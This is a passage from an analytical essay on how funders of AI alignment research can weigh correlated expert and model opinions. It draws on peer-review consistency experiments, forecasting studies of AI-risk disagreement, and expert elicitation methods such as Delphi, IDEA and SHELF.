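However, the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. These reviewers may have used models in ways the detector missed, or something else may have made the reviews more alike. So the data show that reviewers' criticisms have become less distinct, but not how much of the change models caused. A flag also doesn't show whether a model wrote the criticisms or only polished the reviewer's own. If a model wrote them, a funder who counts two agreeing reviewers may be counting two answers from the same model.

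The ICML trial could have helped establish the cause, because it randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to rules that allowed limited use. Average scores were almost identical (3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it), and so were acceptance rates. But Kim, Deng and colleagues did not report whether reviewers of the same paper agreed more often when they could use models, and the averages can't show this, because reviewers' scores could become much more alike without changing the average.

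A summary can also become a shared source for its readers. Claude wrote most of the report, and the Summit's organisers found no errors in it, but checking the facts doesn't show whether another writer would have stressed different results. Everyone who read only the report got the same emphasis.

### Counting models, and people who used them

A funder should group models by origin before counting them. Repeated answers from one model should count as one opinion, and answers from different versions of it should count as roughly one. Models are not separate judges just because different companies made them. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models from Google did. Until someone measures their errors on alignment questions, a funder can reasonably treat all the frontier models as one camp, worth between one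 and two opinions in total.

The funder should also record which experts used a model, which one, and whether they used it to form their view or only to improve their wording. Experts who formed their views with the same model belong in a group with that model. The funder should ask experts about this rather than try to detect it. At ICML, where some reviewers were banned from using models, organisers hid instructions in papers to expose reviewers who gave the papers to a model. They flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, but in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model. Experts are more likely to answer honestly if the funder does not penalise them for using one.

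Experts should write down their rating and reasons before they consult a model, and record any change afterwards. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly measured people's confidence before and after they saw advice from several AIs. The funder can then see what the experts thought without the model and how much it influenced them.

The funder can then use the model to look for objections that none of the experts raised, and ask someone who knows the agenda whether each one is correct. This is a better use of the model than counting its rating as another vote.

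## How much disagreement should count

Counting the experts on each side can exaggerate disagreement, just as it can exaggerate agreement. A funder who asks a hundred alignment researchers about an agenda may find that fifty support it and fifty oppose it. But if the researchers on each side all took their view from one teacher, only two people assessed the agenda, and they disagreed.

A near-even split can be a sign that researchers have formed camps. If a hundred researchers judged independently and each was right two-thirds of the time, they would split 55 to 45 or closer on only about 1% of questions. A funder who sees such a split should suspect that the researchers' judgments are not independent, or that the researchers are less accurate than they seem.

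Now suppose that forty researchers from one camp favour an agenda and ten from another camp oppose it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each favourable opinion double the odds that the agenda will work and each unfavourable one halve them. Errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each camp and are unrelated between camps. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, the two camps are worth

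larger camp: 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.6) ≈ 1.64

smaller camp: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.56

The opinions of the forty and the ten almost cancel out, so a funder who started at 20% should end at 21%. Counting all fifty people as independent would instead multiply the odds by about a billion. With a correlation of 0.1 between the camps, the estimate would still be 21%.

Then one more researcher, from neither camp, reports that she ran her own experiment and opposes the agenda. Her report counts as one full opinion, so it halves the odds and lowers the estimate to 12%. An eleventh member of the smaller camp would barely have changed the estimate. If her experiment were strong enough to divide the odds by 3.1, it would outweigh the other forty researchers combined.

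Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends the principle that when you judge how much a dissenter's opinion should count, you should not rely on the reasoning that led to your own view. On this principle, members of the larger camp should not dismiss a dissenter because they already believe that the agenda works. Otherwise a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts merely on the grounds that they had reached the wrong answer.

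Thomas Kelly objects that this throws away evidence. If two equally good judges look at the same data, and one correctly concludes that they support a probability of 20% while the other concludes 80%, it seems wrong to give both answers equal weight. Christensen replies that the principle covers only how to respond to the disagreement, and that the original data still count. An onlooker who can see that the data support 20% should end up below the midpoint of 50%. So a funder who can read the dissenter's experiment should do so, rather than only deciding how much to trust her.

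### Why researchers disagree

The right response to a disagreement depends on its source. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. For research agendas, a slightly different list is more useful:

| Source | Example | What a funder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | One researcher means that debate is important, the other that it has enough money already | Put one precise claim to both |
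| Different evidence | Each has seen results that the other has not | Have them exchange results, then count each result once |
| Different starting assumptions | One expects powerful AI in three years, the other in twenty | Ask both to rate the agenda under each assumption |
| Different standards of proof | One accepts a theoretical argument, the other wants an experiment | Ask each in advance what result would change their mind |
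| Noise | A researcher would have given a different rating on another day | Collect more ratings and average them |

Disagreement is most useful when it comes from different evidence, because each side knows something the other doesn't. When it comes from different assumptions, one dispute can look like many. Field describes two clusters of beliefs, one in which AI is a tool and one in which it is an agent, which suggests that people who disagree about this will also disagree about much else. A funder who counted each of those disputes separately would overestimate how much there is to resolve.

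### Two committees, the same papers

In Christensen's example of noise, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have often done before with equal success. One gets $43 and the other $45. They used the same figures and method, so at least one of them made a mistake, and neither should remain confident in their answer.

Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, show how much disagreement of this kind to expect among experts. In 2014 the organisers sent a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, in which the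 committees disagreed on 203, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have produced disagreement on about 37% of papers in 2014 and 35% in 2021. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

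Reviewers were assigned to committees at random, so the committees probably did not represent rival camps. The reviewers also answered the same questions about the same papers. But carelessness did not cause all of the disagreement. After adjusting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer, which could reflect taste or expertise.

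In 2021 the organisers showed the senior reviewers the other committee's comments on papers where the decisions differed. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A funder should check whether only one panel noticed a flaw like this before averaging two panels' ratings, because the average would give half the weight to people who did not know about it.

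Two further results matter to a funder who wants to pick the best few of 70 agendas. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so even a unanimous verdict can depend on who happened to be on the panel. The committees also disagreed most about the very best work. One chose 29 of the papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common, barely more than expected by chance.

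Reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than strong work. Cortes and Lawrence found that review scores had almost no correlation with later citations among accepted papers (0.05), but a weak correlation among rejected papers (0.22). Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and agendas are probably harder to judge than finished papers. Still, if two panels rank different agendas first, a funder should not conclude that the panels belong to different schools of thought, because both might agree on which agendas to rule out.

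### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

More ratings will not help if people disagree because they start from different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute studied a disagreement of this kind after its 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about the danger of AI. Some readers thought the participants had not spent enough time on each other's arguments.

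For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, several of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

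Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions caused only part of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously.

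Such stubbornness is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents said their beliefs had changed somewhat, 24% said they had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Some in the last group said that the joint studies had shown when each side's theory holds. The AI participants could not run a joint study to test their claims about 2100.

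Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it. Rosenberg and colleagues had the participants propose questions that would have an answer by 2030, then measured how far each answer should narrow the gap, on average. The best question was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of that would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators found no such abilities.

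For both concerned and sceptical participants, the most informative question that would have an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about these researchers would not change their estimates. Agreement among alignment researchers may therefore have little effect on people who do not already trust their reasoning.

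The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the median forecast for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

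These dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. The groups also had different standards of proof, with sceptics wanting real demonstrations. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in theory, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs.

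*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people cannot disagree if they started with the same probabilities and if their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge among them. Two reasonable groups who understand each other and still disagree may therefore have started from different probabilities, and the theorem does not show which ones an outsider should use.

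The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, so the even split among them does not show that experts in general are evenly divided. The answers about what would change people's minds are unstable. For example, when asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed increasing numbers of people in two incidents by 2030, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. A funder can use answers like these to find out which assumptions separate two camps, but should not expect another meeting to bring the camps together. It is more practical to look for agendas that both camps rate well, each under its own assumptions.

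### When dissent supports the majority

Some disagreement can make the majority more credible. Dellsén (2018), in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, argues that if experts disagree about some issues, outsiders have more reason to trust them on the issues where they agree. In a later argument, Dellsén notes that scientists make mistakes when they assess theories and that social pressure pushes them to conform. If everyone in a field accepts a theory, pressure may be the reason, but a few open dissenters are a sign that people were free to disagree.

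In the earlier example, ten experts all copied one person on 60% of agendas, so any dissent meant they had judged separately. The table extends that example, which starts from 20%, to larger minorities.

| In favour | Against | Funder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 33% |
| 9 | 1 | 99% |
| 8 | 2 | 95% |
| 7 | 3 | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% |

Here unanimity is no better evidence than an even split, but this result assumes that either all the experts copied each other or none did. If nine experts copied each other and only the dissenter thought independently, the nine would count as one opinion and the estimate would be 22%. A single dissent shows only that the dissenter was free to differ, so a funder still needs a reason to think that the others were too.

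Dellsén's argument also has a problem when dissenters leave. Suppose a hundred researchers start work on an agenda. Sixty come to favour it if it will work, but only 30 if it will not, and the rest doubt it. Nine in ten of the doubters then move to other work. That leaves 60 supporters and 4 doubters if the agenda will work, and 30 supporters and 7 doubters if it will not. A funder who surveys the people still working on it will find a large majority in favour (94% or 81%) and a few visible dissenters either way. The funder would learn more by asking how many of the original hundred remain, which is 64 if the agenda will work and 37 if it will not.

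A meeting has the same problem if its organizers don't invite critics, which was part of the complaint about the Summit on Existential Security. The guests may argue vigorously without anyone challenging the meeting's main assumption. People may also feel free to disagree about one subject but not another. A company's researchers might argue openly about which interpretability method is best but hesitate to say that the company should stop funding interpretability. Their disputes about methods would then be little reason to trust their agreement about funding.

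Wright values independence for the different angles it brings to an agenda. Open dissent does not show that the majority considered more than one angle, even where everyone is free to disagree.

### Dividing the work

A funder can spend money without first deciding which camp is right. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that what each scientist should believe and how a community should divide its work are separate questions. Even if every scientist agrees that one method is the most promising, the community may do better if some of them work on another.

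Suppose twenty researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B. With *n* people, A has a 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) probability of working, and B has a 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) probability. A is twice as likely to work as B with the same number of people, but on both agendas each extra person adds less than the one before. If success on either agenda would be enough and their failures are independent, putting all twenty researchers on A gives a 59% chance of success. Moving seven of them to B raises that chance to 67%.

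Researchers who each join the agenda most likely to work will all choose A. Kitcher suggested that a less noble motive, such as wanting credit, can divide them better. If the people on a successful agenda share the credit equally, each of the twenty on A can expect a 3% share, while someone who moved to B alone could expect 6%. People therefore have a reason to move until about five are on B, which gives a 66% chance of success, close to the best possible.

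This incentive is weak if B has no funder. If one organisation provides most of the field's money, its opinion of B may determine whether anyone can afford to work on it. Researchers who overrate B can help the field by continuing to work on it, so a funder does not need to persuade them otherwise. But because work on B can be useful even if B is not the best agenda, the number of people working on an agenda is not a good measure of how many think it is the best.

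### Settling too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's chance of success. In practice, people learn about a method by using it, and if they all abandon it, they stop learning about it. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, notes that once scientists agree on a theory, they tend to rely on it when they test others. If the consensus is mistaken, the error can then spread into later work.

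In computer simulations from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman had each member of a group repeatedly choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Members used whichever method looked better so far, then updated their beliefs based on their own results and those of the members they were connected to. Groups in which everyone saw every result settled on a method faster than groups with fewer connections, but they more often settled on the worse one. When everyone sees the same unlucky results from the better method, they may all abandon it at once, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake.

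As a rough illustration, suppose five teams would each drop a good method after one unlucky trial, and a trial is unlucky 30% of the time. If all five rely on the first team's trial, they all drop the method 30% of the time. If each team runs its own trial before hearing from the others, they all drop it only about 0.2% of the time.

Zollman's 2010 paper uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and they returned to it only in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubborn starting beliefs could protect a group as limited communication does, because some members keep testing the unpopular method. But a group with both could stay divided for too long.

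In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the simulations over a wider range of settings. They found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the group was small, each round produced little data, and the two methods were almost equally good. In the other settings, well-connected groups were about as accurate and faster. They concluded that reducing communication is poor advice in general.

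Alignment research may fall in the range where Zollman's effect appears, because many agendas have only a few teams working on them and decisive results are rare. Nobody has measured this, and hiding results would do obvious harm. A funder can get the same protection by letting everyone share their results while paying at least one team to continue with a method that others have dropped. For example, after Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, some further work on them could be worth funding even if the funder thought DeepMind was probably right.

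### Agendas that fail for different reasons

How much a weakly supported agenda adds depends on what happens when the favoured one fails:

gain from adding an agenda = P(the favoured agenda fails) × P(the added agenda works, given that failure)

Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of working, and a funder can afford one more agenda. B resembles A, and its chance of working is 70% if A works but only 10% if A fails, which makes 40% overall. C has a 15% chance whether or not A works. Adding B raises the chance that at least one agenda works from 50% to 55%, while adding C raises it to 57.5%. The funder should therefore choose C, even if experts are right to think B more promising.

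Wentworth gave the same reason for caring whether bets on newcomers are related. To judge whether two agendas would fail together, a funder can ask what would have to be false for each to fail. Two methods for reading a model's concepts may both fail if those concepts have no counterpart in human thought. Debate could still work in that case, but it would fail if false claims were as easy to defend as true ones. Being unusual is not enough to make an agenda valuable, though. If C had a 1% chance of success, it would add only half a percentage point.

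The calculation also assumes that either agenda would be enough by itself and that C can make progress with the money available. If safety requires several agendas to work together, spreading money too thinly could leave all of them unfinished.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that, since reviewers will make errors, it can be better for the errors to be inconsistent, so that the same type of paper isn't always rejected. The same applies to funders. Suppose two funders each reject a good project half the time. Both will reject it 25% of the time if they judge independently, but 50% of the time if the second follows the first.

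Letting funders decide separately is dangerous when a project could do harm, for example by making AI more capable without making it safer. If ten funders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that when anyone can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. If an agenda could do more harm than wasting money, its only supporter should therefore treat the other funders' refusals as a reason to hold back.

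## Collecting opinions before they mix

When ten funders judge a project separately, they make different mistakes, so someone who could see all ten verdicts would know more than any one of them. A funder can get the same benefit by collecting experts' opinions before the experts hear each other's. Researchers call a planned procedure for this an elicitation. In most elicitations, the organisers choose a panel, write the questions and collect private answers. The experts then exchange reasons and answer privately again, and the organisers combine the results.

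Three well-known procedures are Delphi, IDEA and SHELF. In Delphi, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator sends everyone the group's answers, often with reasons, so the experts don't need to meet. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts clarify the questions, answer privately, see how their answers compare, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and answer privately again. The organisers then combine the final answers mathematically. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private answers but ends with a meeting in which the experts agree on one answer.

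### Choosing people who will make different mistakes

Keeping panel members' answers private will not make their errors independent if they all learned to judge research from the same people. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) explains why their errors may not be independent even if they read different things. In its model, each judge combines several pieces of information that bear on the answer, called cues. How closely two judges agree depends most on how closely the cues agree with each other, but also on how many cues the judges use, how they weight them and how consistently they do so.

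A simplified version of the model shows how this affects errors. Suppose two researchers each average *k* cues and have no cue in common. Once the truth is fixed, the errors in any two cues have a correlation of *r*. The correlation between the researchers' errors is then

ρ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the errors in any two cues have a correlation *r* of 0.5 and each researcher uses two cues, the correlation ρ between the researchers' errors is 0.67. If each uses ten, ρ rises to 0.91, because reading more papers averages out the errors specific to each paper but not the error they all share. Two people who have read entirely different papers on debate could therefore make nearly the same mistake if every paper tested debate on similar models. With an *r* of 0.1 and two cues each, ρ would be only 0.18. So a funder should look for people who rely on different kinds of evidence, such as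 experiments with models, mathematical arguments and studies of human judges.

A funder may have to give up some accuracy to get this variety. In 2012 P. J. Lamberson and Scott Page worked out the best mix of two types of forecaster when people of the same type share more errors than people of different types. Most members of a small group should come from the more accurate type, but most members of a large group should come from the type whose members share fewer errors with each other, even if they are individually less accurate.

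For example, suppose specialists' errors have a variance of 1 and outsiders' errors have a variance of 2. Suppose also that the covariance (the average product of two people's errors) is 0.6 between two specialists, 0.2 between two outsiders, and 0.1 between a specialist and an outsider.

| Panel size | Best mix | Error variance of the best mix's average | Error variance if all are specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
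| 3 | 2 specialists, 1 outsider | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 3 specialists, 9 outsiders | 0.31 | 0.63 |

These numbers are invented, and outsiders who knew nothing about the subject would have a much higher variance. But the example shows why a funder who can afford twelve people should not simply invite the twelve leading specialists.

Who counts as a specialist also depends on the question. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence on expert judgements of safety risks and concluded that experts plausibly deserve special weight, but only on well-understood, local causes. Nobody has that kind of expertise about whether debate will make future AI systems safe, but some people have it about parts of the question, such as how often human judges accept a false argument. A funder can therefore choose panel members for the parts they understand.

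The funder should settle the list of candidates for the panel before finding out what they think of the agenda. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, by contrast, selected people for their concern about existential risk. To check the panel, the funder can have someone predict each member's answer from their employer and training alone. If most of the predictions are right, the panel has too few camps.

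### Questions that everyone reads the same way

A badly written question can make experts share an error or appear to disagree when they don't. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten seed questions, six asking for a percentage and four for a number of people out of 100,000. One specialist's misreading affected the results. That specialist's answers to the last four questions were very different from the other two specialists' answers, and their squared error over all ten questions was about 2,940, compared with 27 and 25 for the other two.

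Williams and colleagues suggest that the change of scale may have caused this, since the specialists' views moved closer together when they discussed the four questions. A funder who saw only the first answers could have mistaken the misreading for informed dissent.

To check that experts will read each question the same way, organisers can ask two people outside the panel to restate it in their own words, and rewrite it if the restatements differ. They can also split a broad claim into parts. For debate, the parts might be whether it helps judges reach the truth in experiments, whether it would still do so with much more capable systems, and whether companies would pay to use it. This can reveal that two experts who give the same overall probability disagree about every part.

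Experts using SHELF give their lowest and highest plausible values before the middle one, because people who start with a single best guess tend to stay too close to it.

### Private first answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions with known answers, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat alone and answered every question five times. Between answers, the students saw nothing new for two questions, the group's average for two, and everyone's individual answers for the other two. The students earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform for its own sake.

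Seeing others' answers greatly narrowed the spread of students' answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range. In a group of 12, the truth is most central when six answers fall on each side of it. The side with fewer answers had about one fewer when students saw others' answers than when they saw none. Students also became more confident. An outsider who took the narrow range and the confidence as signs of accuracy would have been misled.

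Lorenz and colleagues measured the spread, the group's error and confidence, but not the correlation between people's errors. Nor do their results mean that talking made the students worse judges. For any set of numerical answers,

average person's squared error = squared error of the group's average + variance of the answers

If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the average person must have become more accurate. Farrell reanalyzed the data and found this improvement, according to Becker (2018) in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*.

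Collecting experts' opinions privately before they talk to each other mainly helps the funder who is collecting them. After the experts have talked, the funder can no longer tell whether they agree because they had separate evidence or because they moved towards each other's views. Collecting the opinions first takes a few hours and preserves that information.

Even private answers can show signs of an earlier shared source. If twelve experts each say that a probability could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, but their best guesses all fall between 30% and 33%, those guesses agree much more closely than the experts' stated uncertainty would suggest. They may all have started from the same published figure, so the organisers should ask how the experts arrived at their guesses.

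### Who hears whom

Lorenz and colleagues found no significant benefit to the group from sharing answers, but Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found one in a larger experiment, published in 2017. The 1,360 participants estimated quantities with known answers, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Each person answered alone, then revised the answer twice.

Becker and colleagues placed 1,040 of the participants in networks of 40, in which people saw the average answer of those they were connected to. In half the networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In the other half, one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. The remaining 320 participants revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

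In the equal networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, much as it had in Zurich. But the error of the group's average fell by 10%, and the average person's error by 23%. People who revised alone reduced their own error by only 3%, so the chance to revise explains little of the gain. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

In the networks with a central person, the error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Overall, the average did not reliably improve.

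Becker's published figures allow a rough estimate of the effective number of opinions in the equal networks, although Becker did not measure error correlation directly. Becker expressed errors as multiples of the standard deviation of the first answers, so the variance of those answers is 1. The error of the group's average fell from 0.69 to 0.62 after people saw others' answers.

| | Group's squared error | Variance of the answers | Average person's squared error | Effective number of opinions |
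|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 0.48 | 1 | 1.48 | 3.1 |
| Final answers | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.8 |

The last column divides the average person's squared error by the group's. It is approximate because squaring an average error is not the same as averaging squared errors. Still, it shows that forty people's answers can become worth fewer independent opinions, here falling from 3.1 to 1.8, while both the individual answers and their average become more accurate. The drop did no harm by itself, but treating the forty final answers as if they were as independent as the first ones would.

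Becker's explanation for the improvement may not apply to alignment research. People whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, so the average moved towards those answers. The correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was 0.41, or 0.25 after adjusting for how far they started from their neighbours. Someone who is good at judging how many sweets are in a jar may well know it, but alignment researchers rarely find out whether their judgments of agendas were right, so the ones who won't change their judgments may be stubborn rather than accurate.

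One person can gain outsized influence in an open meeting even if everyone is free to speak, because some people talk more or are more persuasive. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) provides evidence of this. On an alignment panel, that person might be a famous researcher whose work everyone else has read. Organisers can limit this person's influence by collecting anonymous written comments and asking others to speak first.

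Whether equal influence is best can depend on how the first answers are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups, again using questions with known answers and measuring only accuracy. Groups with more equal influence did better when the first answers followed a bell curve, but groups in which some people had more influence did better when a few answers were far too high. A few enormous answers can dominate a simple average, and a randomly chosen influential person is unlikely to have given one of them.

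A funder can limit the effect of extreme answers by using the median, without relying on an influential person. In the Zurich experiment, the true number of murders was 198. The average first estimate was 838, and the median was 170.

Organisers must also decide whether to show the panel every answer or only the average. In Zurich, the truth ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers when people saw only the average than when they saw every answer. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found similar improvements in accuracy with either method. Showing every answer is therefore better, and it also lets the panel see whether it is split into two groups.

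### Asking for reasons

The participants in Zurich and in Becker's networks exchanged only numbers. Experts who exchange reasons can find out which evidence they share and avoid counting it twice. That is why explanations help a group in the 2025 model by Srinivasan and colleagues.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, a supervisor updates a forecast after each report and pays experts according to how much their reports improve it. Experts have no reason to put effort into writing an explanation if the supervisor would trust the bare number just as much. The supervisor can solve this by committing in advance to ignore any report without reasons. It is then in each expert's interest to explain truthfully, provided the others do too.

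This is a mathematical result about ideally rational experts, not a trial with people, and it requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the truth. Its experts also see all earlier reports before they answer. Real people might simply move towards what they read, so organisers should collect private answers first and exchange the reasons afterwards. A funder also can't pay for accuracy when nobody will soon know whether an agenda worked. But the funder can easily copy the commitment by telling panel members at the start that an answer without reasons will not count.

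The facilitator can combine the reasons into one list, with each experiment or argument appearing once beside the number of experts who relied on it. If twelve experts cite thirty papers but the list contains only three experiments, the panel's evidence is much narrower than it looked.

### Private second answers, or one agreed answer

After the exchange, the organisers can ask for private answers again, as IDEA does, or ask the group to agree on a single answer, as SHELF does.

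People who change their answers after communicating usually improve them, often even when the group's average gets worse. Pilgrim and Becker (2024) found this in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, which reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the two experiments above. In each trial, one group answered one question with a known answer before and after communicating. Answers moved closer together in 90% of the trials. In groups with one central person, however, individual revisions were no better than chance when the group's average got worse. The most accurate people benefited about as often as everyone else.

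The evidence for complete procedures is also fairly good, but it concerns accuracy, not error correlation. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed 16 comparisons between Delphi and a simple average of separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12 and less accurate in two. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had experts predict 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef and later checked the answers. Pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individual ones. Discussion removed ambiguities in the wording, and accuracy improved further in the second round.

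Predicting whether research findings will hold up is closer to a funder's task than predicting events on a reef. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has helped experts predict accurately which published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Its authors helped develop IDEA, so they are not neutral judges of it. Predictions about a repeated study can also be checked fairly soon, unlike predictions about an alignment agenda.

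*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* is the closest example for choosing what to work on. Participants proposed emerging issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus. The exercise shows that IDEA is practical for questions about priorities, but not that the rankings were accurate, because nobody knew the right scores.

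Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The three neurology specialists answered the ten questions separately, then discussed them and agreed on answers under SHELF. The table shows three measures of answer quality. Scores on the second and third are better when experts put a high probability on the true value.

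| Source of the answers | Squared error of the middle estimate (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| All three, weighted equally | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on two measures and Cooke's method on the third. But this was one panel of three specialists, who had already answered the same questions before the SHELF meeting. SHELF's advantage may therefore come partly from a second attempt at the questions. A facilitator at the meeting could also explain anything unclear. SHELF's answers also had narrower ranges, which may reflect better knowledge or overconfidence.

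Unlike the other trials, this one measured error correlations, which were −0.63, −0.02 and 0.68 for the three pairs of specialists. With only ten questions, these figures are very imprecise, and the true value behind the 0.68 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. It's also impossible to tell from this trial whether discussion made the specialists' errors more alike, because after the meeting there was only one answer to each question.

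When a group has to end with an agreed answer, the funder loses the individual answers that would show whether one person persuaded everyone and whether anyone still disagrees. SHELF partly addresses the pressure to give way by asking the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion. But in judging an alignment agenda, the main concern is that experts' opinions depend on one another, so it is more useful to have each expert answer again privately after the discussion.

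Rae and Alexander found no evidence that elaborate ways of combining expert judgments do better than simple ones, so a funder can start with the median and consider weights and statistical corrections afterwards.

### Twelve people, one agenda

Suppose a funder wants to know whether this statement about debate is true: "An extra $10 million over the next two years would reduce the risk of severe harm more if it went to debate than if it went to capability evaluations." The panel could have two people from each of six camps:

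| Seats | Camp | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Debate and other scalable oversight | The closest knowledge of the experiments, but also the most to gain |
| 3–4 | Capability evaluation | Knowledge of what the money would do in the other agenda |
| 5–6 | Interpretability | Knowledge of whether a debater's internal workings could expose a false claim |
| 7–8 | Theory of agency and abstraction | Reasons why debate might fail with much more capable systems |
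| 9–10 | University machine learning, with no AI safety funding | Different teachers and funders |
| 11–12 | Human judgment, such as a psychologist of persuasion and a statistician | Evidence about when judges accept false arguments |

With the earlier illustrative correlations of 0.6 within a camp and 0.1 between camps, this panel counts as 12/2.6, or about 4.6, independent opinions. Twelve people from one camp would count as about 1.6, and four from each of three camps as about 3.3. One person from each of twelve camps would count as about 5.7, but the funder could not tell a camp's view from its one member's. With two people per camp, the funder can compare their answers, and the camp is still represented if one of them drops out.

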